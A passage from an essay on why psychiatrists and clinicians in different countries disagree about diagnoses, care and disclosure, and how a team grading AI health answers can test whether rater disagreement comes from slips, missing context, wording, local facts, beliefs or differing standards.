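Its researchers interviewed hospital patients in both countries and compared their own diagnoses with those of the hospital staff. Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970) report in *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* that staff in New York tended to diagnose schizophrenia in all kinds of patients except those with addictions or organic disorders. Staff in London diagnosed some kinds of patients mainly with schizophrenia and others mainly with affective (mood) disorders such as depression and mania. In a summary of the project, Gurland concluded that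 these different criteria accounted for the gap in the admission statistics. Cooper and colleagues, who compared consecutive admissions to one hospital in each country, thought that the patients themselves also differed.

Comparing hospitals can't fully separate differences between clinicians from differences between patients, because each hospital's staff see different patients. The project therefore also ran an experiment with a crossed design, which Robert Kendell led and published in 1971. Large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles watched the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English. The two groups disagreed sharply about some patients. For the most disputed one, 69% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British, most of whom diagnosed a personality disorder.

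These percentages show how often two psychiatrists, picked at random, would agree on whether this patient had schizophrenia:

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two British psychiatrists | 96% |
| Two American psychiatrists | 57% |
| One from each country | 32% |

A researcher who recruited only British psychiatrists would have found almost perfect agreement and had no sign that most American psychiatrists would diagnose the patient differently. The Americans also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so their most common diagnosis was a majority view and not a consensus.

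Some of the disagreement arose before anyone chose a diagnosis. In *Similarities and Differences in Patient Evaluation by U.S. and U.K. Psychiatrists*, 33 American and 8 British psychiatrists evaluated 23 American patients, and the American psychiatrists reported almost twice as many symptoms as the British. A stricter definition of schizophrenia wouldn't have removed this difference, because the two groups would have applied it to different lists of symptoms.

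These gaps look more like the result of a professional tradition than of a national culture, in the terms used above, because the broad American idea of schizophrenia was fairly new. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, staff had diagnosed schizophrenia in 28% of a sample of patients from 1932–1941 and in 77% of a sample from 1947–1956. When 16 American-trained psychiatrists later rediagnosed the cases, they found schizophrenia in 42% of the earlier sample and 47% of the later one, so the patients had probably changed little. But American psychiatry had changed, and psychoanalysis had become much more influential in it. *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, by Copeland, Cooper and colleagues, describes how British psychiatrists also differed from one another.

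### Rating mania in three countries

A later experiment used a rating scale, which makes it more like the grading of AI answers. Mackin, Targum and colleagues (2006), in *Culture and assessment of manic symptoms*, showed videotaped interviews with two American patients to 126 English-speaking clinicians who were qualifying as raters for international drug trials. Patient A, a woman, was overenthusiastic about a new job in a department store. Patient B, a man, talked fast, expressed grandiose ideas and could hardly sit still. The clinicians scored both on the Young Mania Rating Scale, which has 11 items and a maximum score of 60.

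| Raters | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from India | 30.5 | 40.8 |
| 82 from the US | 31.6 | 38.6 |
| 20 from the UK | 20.6 | 27.1 |

The British average was below the American average by 11 points for patient A and 11.5 points for patient B. Raters from the same country differed much less. Judging from the published standard errors, individual Americans typically scored within about three points of their national average. If the three countries are weighted equally, the rater's country accounts for roughly 80% of the variance in the scores for each patient. Cultural zones explained far less, 1.1% to 6.5%, in the best datasets of lay ratings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the lay percentages are calculated across many items and the 80% is calculated for one patient at a time.

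The three groups differed mostly in how severe their ratings were overall. All three rated patient B as more severely ill than patient A, but the British rated both patients as less ill than the other groups did. The Indian raters scored patient A slightly lower than the Americans did and patient B slightly higher, and only the difference for patient B was statistically significant. The paper's statement that Indian raters considered the patients significantly more ill than American raters did is therefore true only of patient B.

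Differences in average scores between countries matter because drug trials use cut-offs. If a trial admitted only patients who scored at least 25, the average American or Indian rater would admit patient A, and the average British rater would reject her. Mackin and colleagues add that a patient would more easily meet the usual definition of improvement, a 50% drop in the score, with a British rater. That is true if British raters always score about 11 points lower. If a patient's American score fell by 50%, from 32 to 16, the British score would fall by 76%, from 21 to 5. But British raters also gave both patients about two thirds of the American score, and if that ratio held throughout treatment, the percentage drop would be the same in both countries. Two patients are too few to tell whether British raters score lower by a fixed number of points or by a fixed proportion, and a developer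 who wanted to adjust for strict raters would need to know the same thing about them.

The experiment can't show that culture caused the gap. If each country's raters had trained together, for example, a shared instructor could have produced it. When critics asked for more information about the raters' backgrounds, Mackin conceded in *Authors' reply* (2007) that the data were not available. Another limitation is that both patients were American. British psychiatrists might expect Americans to be excitable, and so rate an excited American more leniently than an excited British patient. Mackin agreed that ideas of normal behaviour probably vary with nationality. The 1971 experiment is stronger on this point because it included patients from both countries.

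There is also reason to doubt that British psychiatrists have a lasting tendency to underrate mania. In the older comparison of 23 American patients, they tended to report more symptoms such as elation than the American psychiatrists did. In 2006, the British scored elevated mood lower. Either psychiatrists' rating habits in the two countries changed between the studies, or one or both of the small British groups were unusual.

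Psychiatrists in different countries may also emphasise different symptoms. Healio (2015), a medical news site, reported on research by Biswas and colleagues in which psychiatrists in India more commonly relied on anger, agitation and violent behaviour to diagnose mania, while those in the United States relied most on rapid speech and distractibility. Both groups looked for grandiosity and a reduced need for sleep. An average score could hide these differences. They may arise only because the Indian psychiatrists see more patients who are violent by the time they reach a clinic.

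### What did standard interviews and criteria remove?

Two psychiatrists can give a patient different diagnoses because they obtained different information, interpreted the same information differently, or applied different rules for turning symptoms into a diagnosis. Psychiatry developed a remedy for each problem. A standardised interview sets out what to ask, a glossary defines what counts as a symptom, and diagnostic criteria specify which symptoms a disorder requires and how long they must last. The third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III (1980), introduced such criteria for the whole of psychiatry. It required signs of schizophrenia to last at least six months, which excluded many patients whom New York hospitals would have diagnosed with it.

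The World Health Organization had already tried a common interview in its International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which began in the 1960s. Psychiatrists at nine centres, including Ibadan in Nigeria, Agra in India and Cali in Colombia, examined 1,202 patients using translations of the same interview. A computer program then classified the patients by applying one set of rules to their recorded symptoms. Its classifications usually matched the local psychiatrists' diagnoses, but psychiatrists in Washington and Moscow used the term schizophrenia more broadly than the others. They still followed different rules despite the common interview, but researchers could see the difference because everyone had recorded symptoms in the same way.

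A descendant of that interview, the Schedules for Clinical Assessment in Neuropsychiatry, has more than 1,400 items. In 1998 four psychiatrists from the United States, Britain and Ireland met six Taiwanese colleagues in Taipei, and both groups used it to rate transcripts of interviews with 16 Chinese patients. Their average ratings differed significantly in seven of 12 groups of symptoms. The Taiwanese gave higher ratings for worry and tension, as everyone had predicted, and for low mood, where everyone had predicted the opposite. When the researchers reduced each rating to whether the symptom was clinically significant, only three of the seven differences remained significant, partly because yes-or-no ratings discard differences of degree.

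Later field trials measured how well clinicians agree when they use the official criteria, and the results depend heavily on the trial's design. In the trials of DSM-5, the manual's 2013 edition, two clinicians in the United States or Canada interviewed the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Kappa was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.28 for major depression. For ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification, Reed and colleagues (2018) studied 1,806 patients at 28 centres in 13 countries. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder, and was 0.87 for schizophrenia.

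Both ICD-11 clinicians attended the same interview, so they heard the same answers. In the DSM-5 trials, the clinicians interviewed the patient separately, and the patient could mention hearing voices to only one of them or feel better by the second interview. The difference therefore doesn't show that the ICD-11 criteria are twice as good. Rating a chatbot's answer is closer to the ICD-11 situation, because every rater sees the same text.

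Neither trial tested whether clinicians in different countries agree. Each pair of clinicians in the ICD-11 study worked at the same centre. If every clinician in one country diagnosed a patient with schizophrenia and every clinician in another diagnosed the same patient with bipolar disorder, kappa could still be 1 in both countries. High agreement at 28 centres could therefore reflect 28 different local conventions, although the shared criteria make that unlikely.

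Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. They asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 15 European and four South American countries to diagnose two of nine written cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors reading the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often than beginners.

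Agreement depended far more on the case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors gave the intended diagnosis. For a case intended as schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that some doctors focused on the prominent obsessions and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under the official rules.

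The study didn't compare the countries, which had contributed very unequal numbers of diagnoses. The 41% to 37% split could mean that doctors in every country were divided, or that some countries leaned heavily one way and some the other. The study does show that 45 years after DSM-III, doctors with access to official criteria still often reach different diagnoses from the same information. It doesn't show that diagnostic criteria fail, since nobody had told the doctors to apply them systematically.

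Boberg and colleagues also point out that psychiatrists have lowered their standard for good agreement. In the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss considered only a kappa above 0.7 satisfactory. In the DSM-5 trials, anything from 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good", including the result for schizophrenia.

### Agreement about the wrong category

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman argued in 1977 that even if clinicians everywhere agreed, they could all be wrong. He used the term "category fallacy" for the mistake of taking a diagnosis developed in one culture, applying it to people in another where it may not fit, and assuming it is valid there because clinicians can identify it reliably.

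Kleinman later illustrated this with a reversal borrowed from the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere. Many people in South Asia associate weakness and anxiety with the loss of semen, and clinicians there recognise a syndrome based on this. A South Asian psychiatrist could write precise criteria for it, translate them, train American interviewers until they all agreed, and publish the prevalence of semen-loss syndrome in the United States. Kappa might be excellent, but Americans don't usually connect these complaints with one another or with semen, so the prevalence figure wouldn't describe any illness they have.

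Kleinman made a related criticism of the World Health Organization's pilot study. The researchers had selected patients who fitted a common template, so they were bound to find similar patients in every country. Patients whose illness took a local form were more likely to be left out.

Kleinman's research in China shows why the issue is hard to settle. In 1980 he examined 100 patients in Hunan whom Chinese doctors had diagnosed with neurasthenia, a condition of exhaustion, headaches and poor sleep, and found that 87 met the DSM-III criteria for major depression. Defenders of the American category can point out that it fitted most of the patients and that many improved on antidepressants. Kleinman argued that medication often eased symptoms without ending the illness, because the patients still had problems at work and at home. The diagnosis of depression helped in choosing a drug, but it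 missed much of what the patients were suffering from.

The wording of an interview can create similar problems. The psychiatrists in Taipei found that the English word "guilt" has no exact Chinese equivalent, so they added a question about losing face. They also changed a question about whether the patient still enjoyed things. In Taiwan, admitting to enjoyment can sound like boasting, so a healthy person might give the same answer as a depressed one. Two raters scoring that answer could agree perfectly on a symptom the person didn't have. The new question asks whether the patient has been doing less of particular activities.

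### What do patients think is wrong?

Kleinman recommended that clinicians ask about a patient's explanatory model, which is what the patient believes the illness is, what caused it, what it will do and what would help. *Assessing explanatory models common mental disorders* (2006) compared these beliefs among people of Bangladeshi, black Caribbean and white British backgrounds in Britain. The Bangladeshi participants gave spiritual or physical causes more often than the other two groups did. The Bangladeshi and black Caribbean participants preferred medical and spiritual treatment more than did the white British participants, who preferred to manage alone or get social support.

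The study also found that people's explanations did not always match the treatments they wanted. Someone who attributes her distress to a spiritual cause may still want tablets. So a clinician can't use a patient's ethnic group, or even her own account of the cause, to infer what kind of help she will accept.

DSM-5 replaced an older list of "culture-bound syndromes" with cultural concepts of distress. These include syndromes, in which symptoms tend to occur together in a particular group, everyday ways of expressing distress, and beliefs about its cause. In Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, *kufungisisa* means "thinking too much". It can be a complaint in itself or an explanation for anxiety and depression. A clinician unfamiliar with the term might mistake it for a minor worry.

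DSM-5 also includes the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions for use early in an assessment. The clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends, what she thinks is causing it, who supports her, what has stopped her from getting help, and whether she is concerned that she and the clinician might misunderstand each other. Clinicians ask every patient the same questions, so they are less tempted to guess the answers from a patient's nationality.

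Lewis-Fernández and colleagues (2017) reported a field trial with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries: the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Peru, Kenya and India. Patients and clinicians generally found the interview feasible, acceptable and useful. But the trial was not designed to show whether the interview changes diagnoses or makes them more accurate.

There is better evidence on diagnosis for the longer outline on which the interview is based. Adeponle and colleagues (2012) reviewed 323 patients whom clinicians had referred to a cultural consultation service in Montreal, where specialists worked with interpreters and people who knew the patient's culture. The service changed the diagnosis to a non-psychotic disorder for 34 of the 70 patients referred with a psychotic disorder, and to a psychotic disorder for only 12 of the other 253.

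This large change isn't the effect of asking 16 questions. Clinicians had presumably referred these patients because they were unsure about them, and the service offered much more than an interview. The consultants also knew the original diagnosis, and nobody independently checked whether theirs was better. A much more informative trial would randomly assign ordinary patients to an assessment with or without the interview, then compare each diagnosis with an independent one.

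### From diagnosis to what clinicians do

Safety ratings of AI answers are mostly about conduct, such as whether to involve the family, send the user to hospital or tell her a frightening truth. Countries regulate this conduct, so a clinician's view of a good answer may partly reflect the rules at home. The rules on families and confidentiality differ a good deal for adults:

| Country | Rule |
|---|---|
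| UK | General Medical Council guidance tells doctors usually to respect a competent patient's refusal to share information, even if it puts her own life at risk. |
| US | The federal privacy rule lets a clinician warn a relative who could help to prevent a serious and imminent threat, but doesn't require it. |
| India | Under the Mental Healthcare Act 2017, a patient can choose a representative, who need not be a relative and can receive information about her care. |
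| Japan | A family member's consent can authorise hospital treatment for a patient whose condition prevents her from consenting. |
| China | Under the 2013 Mental Health Law, a hospital needs a guardian's consent to admit a person with a severe disorder who is a danger only to herself. |

Like views on involving the family, these rules don't follow a clear regional pattern. India's law lets an adult choose a friend instead of her parents. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 gives the patient's "nearest relative", often a parent or spouse, the power to object to a longer compulsory admission. Parliament decided in 2025 to replace the nearest relative with someone the patient nominates.

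Written law is also a poor guide to how often clinicians admit patients against their will. Sheridan Rains and colleagues (2019) compared involuntary hospital admissions in 22 countries, mostly in Europe. The annual rate ranged from 14.5 per 100,000 people in Italy to 282 in Austria, with a median of 106. They found no clear link between these rates and the features of each country's law. Rates tended to be higher in countries with more psychiatric beds and higher health care spending, which suggests that clinicians' decisions depend partly on available resources.

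Places within one country can differ even more. Lee and Cohen (2020) found that emergency psychiatric detentions ranged from 29 per 100,000 people in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. States count detentions differently, and many detentions never lead to a long admission, so the 33-fold gap exaggerates the difference in practice. Still, two American clinicians judging whether a chatbot should send someone to an emergency department may picture very different consequences.

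Countries also differ on whether attempted suicide is a crime. In 2023 the World Health Organization counted at least 23 countries where it was. Pakistan's parliament repealed the offence in 2022, and Malaysia and Ghana followed in 2023. India's new criminal code, in force since July 2024, dropped the general offence but still punishes a suicide attempt intended to influence a public official. In January 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled the country's ban unconstitutional. In 2025 Bangladesh's colonial-era Penal Code still allowed up to a year in prison for an attempt.

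These changes can leave clinicians with outdated habits. A doctor who trained in Karachi or Nairobi when hospitals could expose patients to the police may have learned to record an overdose as an accident. The doctor might still advise discretion after the law has changed, from habit or because the stigma remains.

### Telling patients grave news

Clinicians have also disagreed about whether to tell patients they have cancer. Thomsen and colleagues (1993) sent gastroenterologists across Europe the same invented case of bowel cancer, and 260 from 27 countries replied. Those in northern Europe said they would usually tell the patient, while those in southern and eastern Europe would more often conceal the diagnosis and tell a relative. This was a crossed design, but the gastroenterologists chose whether to reply and only described what they would do.

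Such differences can change over time. In 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90% of physicians at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues asked physicians in Rochester, New York, similar questions and found that 97% preferred to tell patients. This change among American physicians was larger than the differences between most countries today. Between the two surveys, treatments had improved and patients' rights had become much more important in medical ethics.

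Patients within one city can be just as divided. Blackhall and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 older people in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, and asked whether a doctor should tell a patient that a cancer had spread. The share who said yes was 47% among Korean Americans, 65% among Mexican Americans, 87% among European Americans and 88% among African Americans. All four groups lived under the same state law, so law can't explain the gap. Ethnicity can't predict an individual's answer either, since the Korean Americans were split almost evenly.

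Some laws leave it partly to doctors whether to tell patients about their condition. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain the condition and treatment to the patient, or to close relatives if telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. Two doctors following this law could therefore disagree about whether to tell a particular patient.

### The 19-year-old's parents and the police

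National rules on confidentiality could affect how clinicians rate the answer that urges the 19-year-old to tell her family. A British psychiatrist may rate it lower than a Chinese psychiatrist does, because under British guidance adults usually decide who learns about their health, while in China relatives have a formal role when someone is at risk.

But none of the rules in the table would obviously require anyone to tell her parents. She is an adult in all five countries, has no plan to kill herself and has not mentioned a severe mental disorder. China's rule concerns compulsory admission, and Japan's concerns people who can't consent to treatment. If the two psychiatrists disagree about the answer, the law is at most an indirect cause, and they could still disagree after reading each other's statutes.

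Whether it is safe to advise calling the police depends partly on the law on suicide. Suppose the chatbot also tells her to call the police if she feels unable to keep herself safe. Expert panels in English-speaking countries have recommended the police as one source of help for a person at risk, and a clinician in Australia might credit the answer for this. If she lives in Dhaka, a call after an attempt could expose her to prosecution. Suicidal thoughts are not a crime there, but she may not know that, and a warning about the police could discourage her from telling anyone.

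The Australian clinician would probably withdraw the credit on learning that she lives in Bangladesh and could be prosecuted there for attempting suicide. Another clinician might keep it, arguing that the police are the only people who could reach her in time and that prosecution is better than death. To judge that argument, a rater would need to know how often the police in Dhaka charge people who attempt suicide and how quickly an ambulance would arrive.

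## How can a team find out why its experts disagree?

The two clinicians who judged the advice to call the police could have given it the same rating at first. Their disagreement became clear only from the facts about Bangladesh.

A team can't tell from differing marks why its raters disagree, and it needs to know because a remedy for one cause can be wrong for another. More training helps a clinician who has misread a criterion, but it would only teach a clinician with a considered objection to stop recording that objection. The table lists six causes of disagreement, and a single case can have several.

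| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or inconsistency | Give the rater the same response again some weeks later | Correct slips, shorten sessions or average several marks |
| Missing information about the user | Supply the missing details and ask for a new mark | Write the details into the case, or grade several versions of it |
| Different reading of the criterion or scale | Reword the criterion, or have everyone rate the same anchor responses | Rewrite or split the criterion, and rescale if only the use of numbers differs |
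| Different local facts | Give every rater the same facts about the user's surroundings | State the place in the case and adapt the criterion to it |
| Different beliefs about the evidence | Ask what each rater expects to happen, then show everyone the same evidence | Update the criterion, or record the question as open |
| Difference of standard | Settle everything above, then vary only the disputed feature | Keep both judgments and choose openly how to combine them |

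The difference of standard comes last because a team can recognise it only after dealing with the others.

### Grading the same response twice

To measure how consistent each clinician is, a team mixes some responses the clinician has already rated into a later batch without saying which they are. It then compares how often clinicians contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another.

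For met-or-not-met marks, the comparison is exact under a simple assumption. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that each of two clinicians marks a particular response as met on any one occasion, and suppose that each occasion is independent. Averaged over all responses,

$$D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{within}} + \overline{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

$D_{\text{between}}$ is how often the two clinicians differ, $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often a clinician differs from their own earlier mark, and the last term is the stable difference between the two clinicians. Two HealthBench physicians differ on about 22% of marks. If they also changed a hypothetical 8% of their own marks on a second look, inconsistency would account for 8 of those 22 percentage points, and 14 would need another explanation. At a hypothetical 20%, only about 2 points would need one.

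Clinicians who remember their earlier marks will look more consistent than they are, so the rounds of marking should be several weeks apart and the batches should be large. A clinician may also have changed their mind for a good reason in the meantime.

Repeating the exercise with an LLM grader is cheap. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) sent some requests to six inexpensive models three times each. Agreement between a model's repeats (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. High consistency rules out slips, but a grader that misreads a criterion the same way every time will also be consistent.

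### Supplying what the user left out

HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when the user had left something out. A team can test whether missing details are dividing its own raters by writing two or three completed versions of a case and randomly assigning clinicians to them. For example, the 19-year-old's parents might have helped her through a bad time before in one version, while her father beats her in another. If clinicians agree within each version but split on the original, they had been making different assumptions about her family.

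The team has to look at the disagreement as well as the average rating. Adding details to a case can shift everyone's ratings by the same amount without changing the disagreement. The details can even create disagreement, if clinicians who agreed about a vague case weigh them differently.

Context probably affects safety scores. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, including 15,555 conversations about health. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of the responses from 1 to 7, seeing only the last few turns. By these scores, 21% to 26% of the health conversations in each country were high-risk, meaning that at least one response scored 3 or less. The model then scored the responses again with a profile of the user, based on what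 they had revealed in earlier conversations.

With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe without it were judged unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice went from one of the safest topics to one of the riskiest, since a workout that suits most people can injure someone with a hernia. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest increase.

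An LLM did all the scoring, so the figures don't show how clinicians would have judged the same responses. The second set of instructions also asked whether the response was safe for this specific user, which may have led the model to flag more dangers. With only one grader, the study can't show whether context makes graders agree more. It does suggest that clinicians who grade isolated responses are often answering a different question from the one that matters to the user.

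### Facts about the place

Facts about the user's surroundings need a separate test, because a rater who knows a lot about the 19-year-old may still not know which helplines work in her country. The team gives every rater a short sheet with the emergency number, the relevant law, and the nearest service and its opening hours, then asks them to grade the response again.

In the Japanese version of HealthBench, one criterion for a conversation about chest pain originally required the Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 responses in Japanese from 18 models, and none met the criterion when it was only translated. When they changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 responses met it, though the idea of good care for chest pain had stayed the same. The overall score of one response by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

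But adapting the facts didn't make Japanese physicians agree with one another. Two of them independently marked each response against the adapted criteria, and they differed on about 24% of the 911 judgments they both made (kappa was 0.51). Local facts can therefore explain some disagreements completely but leave many others unexplained, even within one country.

### Do the raters read the criterion the same way?

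A team can test whether wording is causing the disagreement by writing the criterion in two ways that mean the same thing and putting the two versions in different batches. A rater who marks one version as met and the other as not met for the same response has misread at least one of them. If two raters disagree on one wording but agree on the other, the team should keep the wording they agree on, after checking that it still has the intended meaning.

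Han and Kim tried this with LLM graders, using 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in an emotional support conversation. They wrote each criterion in both Korean and English as a plain requirement, as a negative sentence with the same meaning, with a condition, and with an exception. Models from different companies agreed less with the Korean rubric (kappa of 0.687) than with the English one (0.745), although the conversations were the same.

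Much of the gap came from sentence structure. In short dialogues written for the test, agreement was 0.83 in Korean and 0.89 in English on the plain requirements, but 0.51 and 0.78 on the negative versions. One Korean criterion was, in effect, that the counsellor must not finish the last turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but still marked the criterion as violated. Across the six models, graders gave contradictory verdicts on two versions of a criterion with the same meaning 11% to 15% of the time.

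These graders were all models, and Han and Kim had no human marks to compare them with. Claude also wrote the criteria and translated the conversations, and no human reviewed its work. Korean clinicians may have no trouble with a Korean double negative. A team that compares clinicians across languages should still test two wordings in each language, because it could easily mistake a clumsy translation for a cultural difference. Stating requirements positively is also an easy precaution.

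The language of the conversation can affect an LLM grader too. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave two models a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy, and asked how likely they were to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 when the message was in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 and 46. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, likewise found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B judged depression less severe in Chinese than in English. Newer models may behave differently, but a grader with this bias would find a difference between countries even if their clinicians agreed completely.

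### Anchoring vignettes

Raters can understand a criterion in the same way and still use the rating scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced a method for this problem in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, for survey questions that people answer about themselves. One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live the longest in India but report the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report the least, so Bihar would seem to be the healthiest state if the answers were taken at face value.

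Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people. Respondents rate themselves and then rate several of these invented people on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if one person rates the invented people lower than another does, the two are probably using the scale differently. The researchers can then correct the self-ratings for this difference.

A safety team can use fixed responses as anchors. Suppose clinician E grades only one chatbot's answers, clinician F grades only another's, and both grade the same weak anchor and strong anchor. The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to that clinician's ratings of the anchors: 1 for below the weak anchor, 2 for level with it, 3 for between the two, 4 for level with the strong anchor and 5 for above it.

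| | Weak anchor | Strong anchor | New answer | New answer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician E | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Clinician F | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

E gave the first chatbot's answer a 4, and F gave the second's a 3, so the original ratings favour the first. But E judged the first answer to be worse than the strong anchor, while F judged the second to be as good as it, so the second chatbot ranks higher after rescaling. King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes, which divide the scale more finely.

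The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a rater uses the scale the same way for the anchors as for everything else. This is probably easier to achieve with chatbot answers than in surveys, where people may judge themselves by a different standard than they use for strangers. *Vignette equivalence* means that all raters see the same level of quality in an anchor, apart from random error. This second assumption would fail if the strong anchor urged the user to tell her family, because clinicians would disagree about whether that answer was strong.

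*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* reports that both assumptions failed among adults aged 50 and over who rated their own mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries. Vignette equivalence held within some of the countries but not between them, which is where a cross-cultural team would most need it. The researchers could check response consistency against objective measures of mobility and cognition, but there is no such measure of how good an answer to a suicidal person is.

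Choosing anchors carefully may help. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (2026) cites earlier research that general descriptions of health violate the assumptions less often than descriptions of particular diseases. A safety team could similarly use anchors whose merits nobody disputes, such as an answer with a dead phone number and one with a working number and a kind tone. Ratings of these anchors would show how clinicians use the rating scale in general, but not how strict a clinician is about disclaimers or families.

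### When rescaling removes a standard

Rescaling removes a strict rater's severity whether it comes from habit or from a considered standard. Suppose F believes that an answer is unsafe unless it says that it comes from an AI. Neither anchor says this, and neither does the new answer, so F marks all three down. F rates the new answer 3, meaning "not good enough to send", but rescaling raises it to 4, which would pass if the developer required a 4. F's objection applies equally to all three answers, so comparing them with one another removes it.

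One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues illustrates the risk. The psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on boundaries, and would probably have given anchors without a disclaimer a 2 as well. Rescaling would then have placed nearly every response level with those anchors, removing the psychiatrist's main complaint about these chatbots from the data.

Before rescaling, a team should ask each rater what the numbers mean in practice. One way is to ask about every anchor, "Would you be willing for a patient to receive this?" If E and F would both send the strong anchor, which E rated 5 and F rated 3, they use the numbers differently and rescaling does no harm. If F would refuse to send it, the low rating is a judgment about safety, and the team should not rescale it.

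### Criteria that work differently across groups

Rescaling also treats each clinician as equally strict about everything, but groups of clinicians may be strict about different things. Educational testers look for a similar pattern in exams, called differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when equally able students from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A rubric criterion shows DIF when equally strict raters from different groups have different chances of marking it as met for the same responses.

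One common test uses a Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch. With a term added for groups, it is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = v_i - s_r - d_c - m_{cg}$$

$P$ is the chance that rater $r$ marks criterion $c$ as met for response $i$. It rises with the quality of the response, $v_i$, and falls with the rater's strictness, $s_r$, and the difficulty of the criterion, $d_c$. The last term, $m_{cg}$, is how much harder the criterion is to meet when the rater belongs to group $g$. If $m_{cg}$ is zero for every group, the criterion works the same way for all of them.

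The test would find that the two invented groups of clinicians, who each passed 70% of criteria on average, differ on two criteria. Group 1 passed 80% of answers on involving the family (odds of 4 to 1) and group 2 passed 40% (odds of 2 to 3), so the odds of a pass are six times as high in group 1. On making clear that the answer comes from an AI, the odds are six times as high in group 2. The odds are equal on urgent help, so the team knows to ask about the other two criteria.

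Clinicians show this pattern when they rate psychiatric symptoms. In *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* (2013), Khan, Yavorsky and colleagues analysed ratings by 1,169 trained raters in six regions. Each rater watched one of 13 American training videos of actors playing patients with schizophrenia, then scored 30 symptoms. In a Rasch model, the difficulty of a symptom is roughly how ill a patient must be before raters score it highly. The difficulty of stereotyped thinking was 0.69 in India and 0.21 in both the United States and Northern Europe. The difficulty of tension ranged from 0.72 to 1.38, and was highest in India.

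Khan and colleagues suggest that translation or different cultural interpretations could explain the gaps. The gaps could also come from the videos, since each rater scored only one and the regions may have seen different mixes. The results can help a team decide which symptoms training should cover in each region, but they don't show which raters are right.

Language models can be tested the same way, by giving each one its own term for each item. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this for hate speech ratings and found that language models seemed to take the most severe items more literally than people did, while applying the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. An LLM grader could therefore be as strict as clinicians on average but still disagree with them on the criteria that matter most.

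DIF tests compare each criterion with the others, so if a group is stricter about every criterion for the same cultural reason, the whole difference will appear as general strictness and the test will flag no criterion. King and colleagues make a related objection to treating the remaining questions as a neutral standard, because each of those questions is also suspect when its turn comes to be tested. A team therefore needs at least a few criteria that it has independent reason to think both groups interpret and value alike.

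### What do the raters expect to happen?

One clinician might oppose telling the 19-year-old's parents because she expects it to make the 19-year-old less safe. Another might oppose it because the decision belongs to the 19-year-old, even if telling them would make her safer. To tell these reasons apart, the team can ask each clinician for a forecast: of 100 users in her position who receive this answer, how many will be in more danger a week later than if the answer had left out their parents? Clinicians who make the same forecast but give different marks must disagree about something other than that danger. If their forecasts differ, the team can show everyone the same evidence and ask again.

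Clinical guidelines summarize the evidence, but clinicians' criteria sometimes contradict them. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) audited the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of conversations with health professionals. They used a language model to compare each criterion with guidelines and other authoritative documents, and checked some of its work by hand.

| Result of the comparison | Criteria |
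|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The document says there is no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 |
| The criterion isn't about a clinical matter | 150 |

Whether the 28 contradictions are mistakes depends on whose guidelines the model used, and the description of the audit doesn't name the countries those guidelines came from. Hisada and colleagues had to replace American stages of high blood pressure with Japanese ones, so a criterion that follows a Japanese guideline could contradict an American one without being a mistake. A team that repeats the audit should compare each criterion with the guidelines its author works under, and then with those of the user's country.

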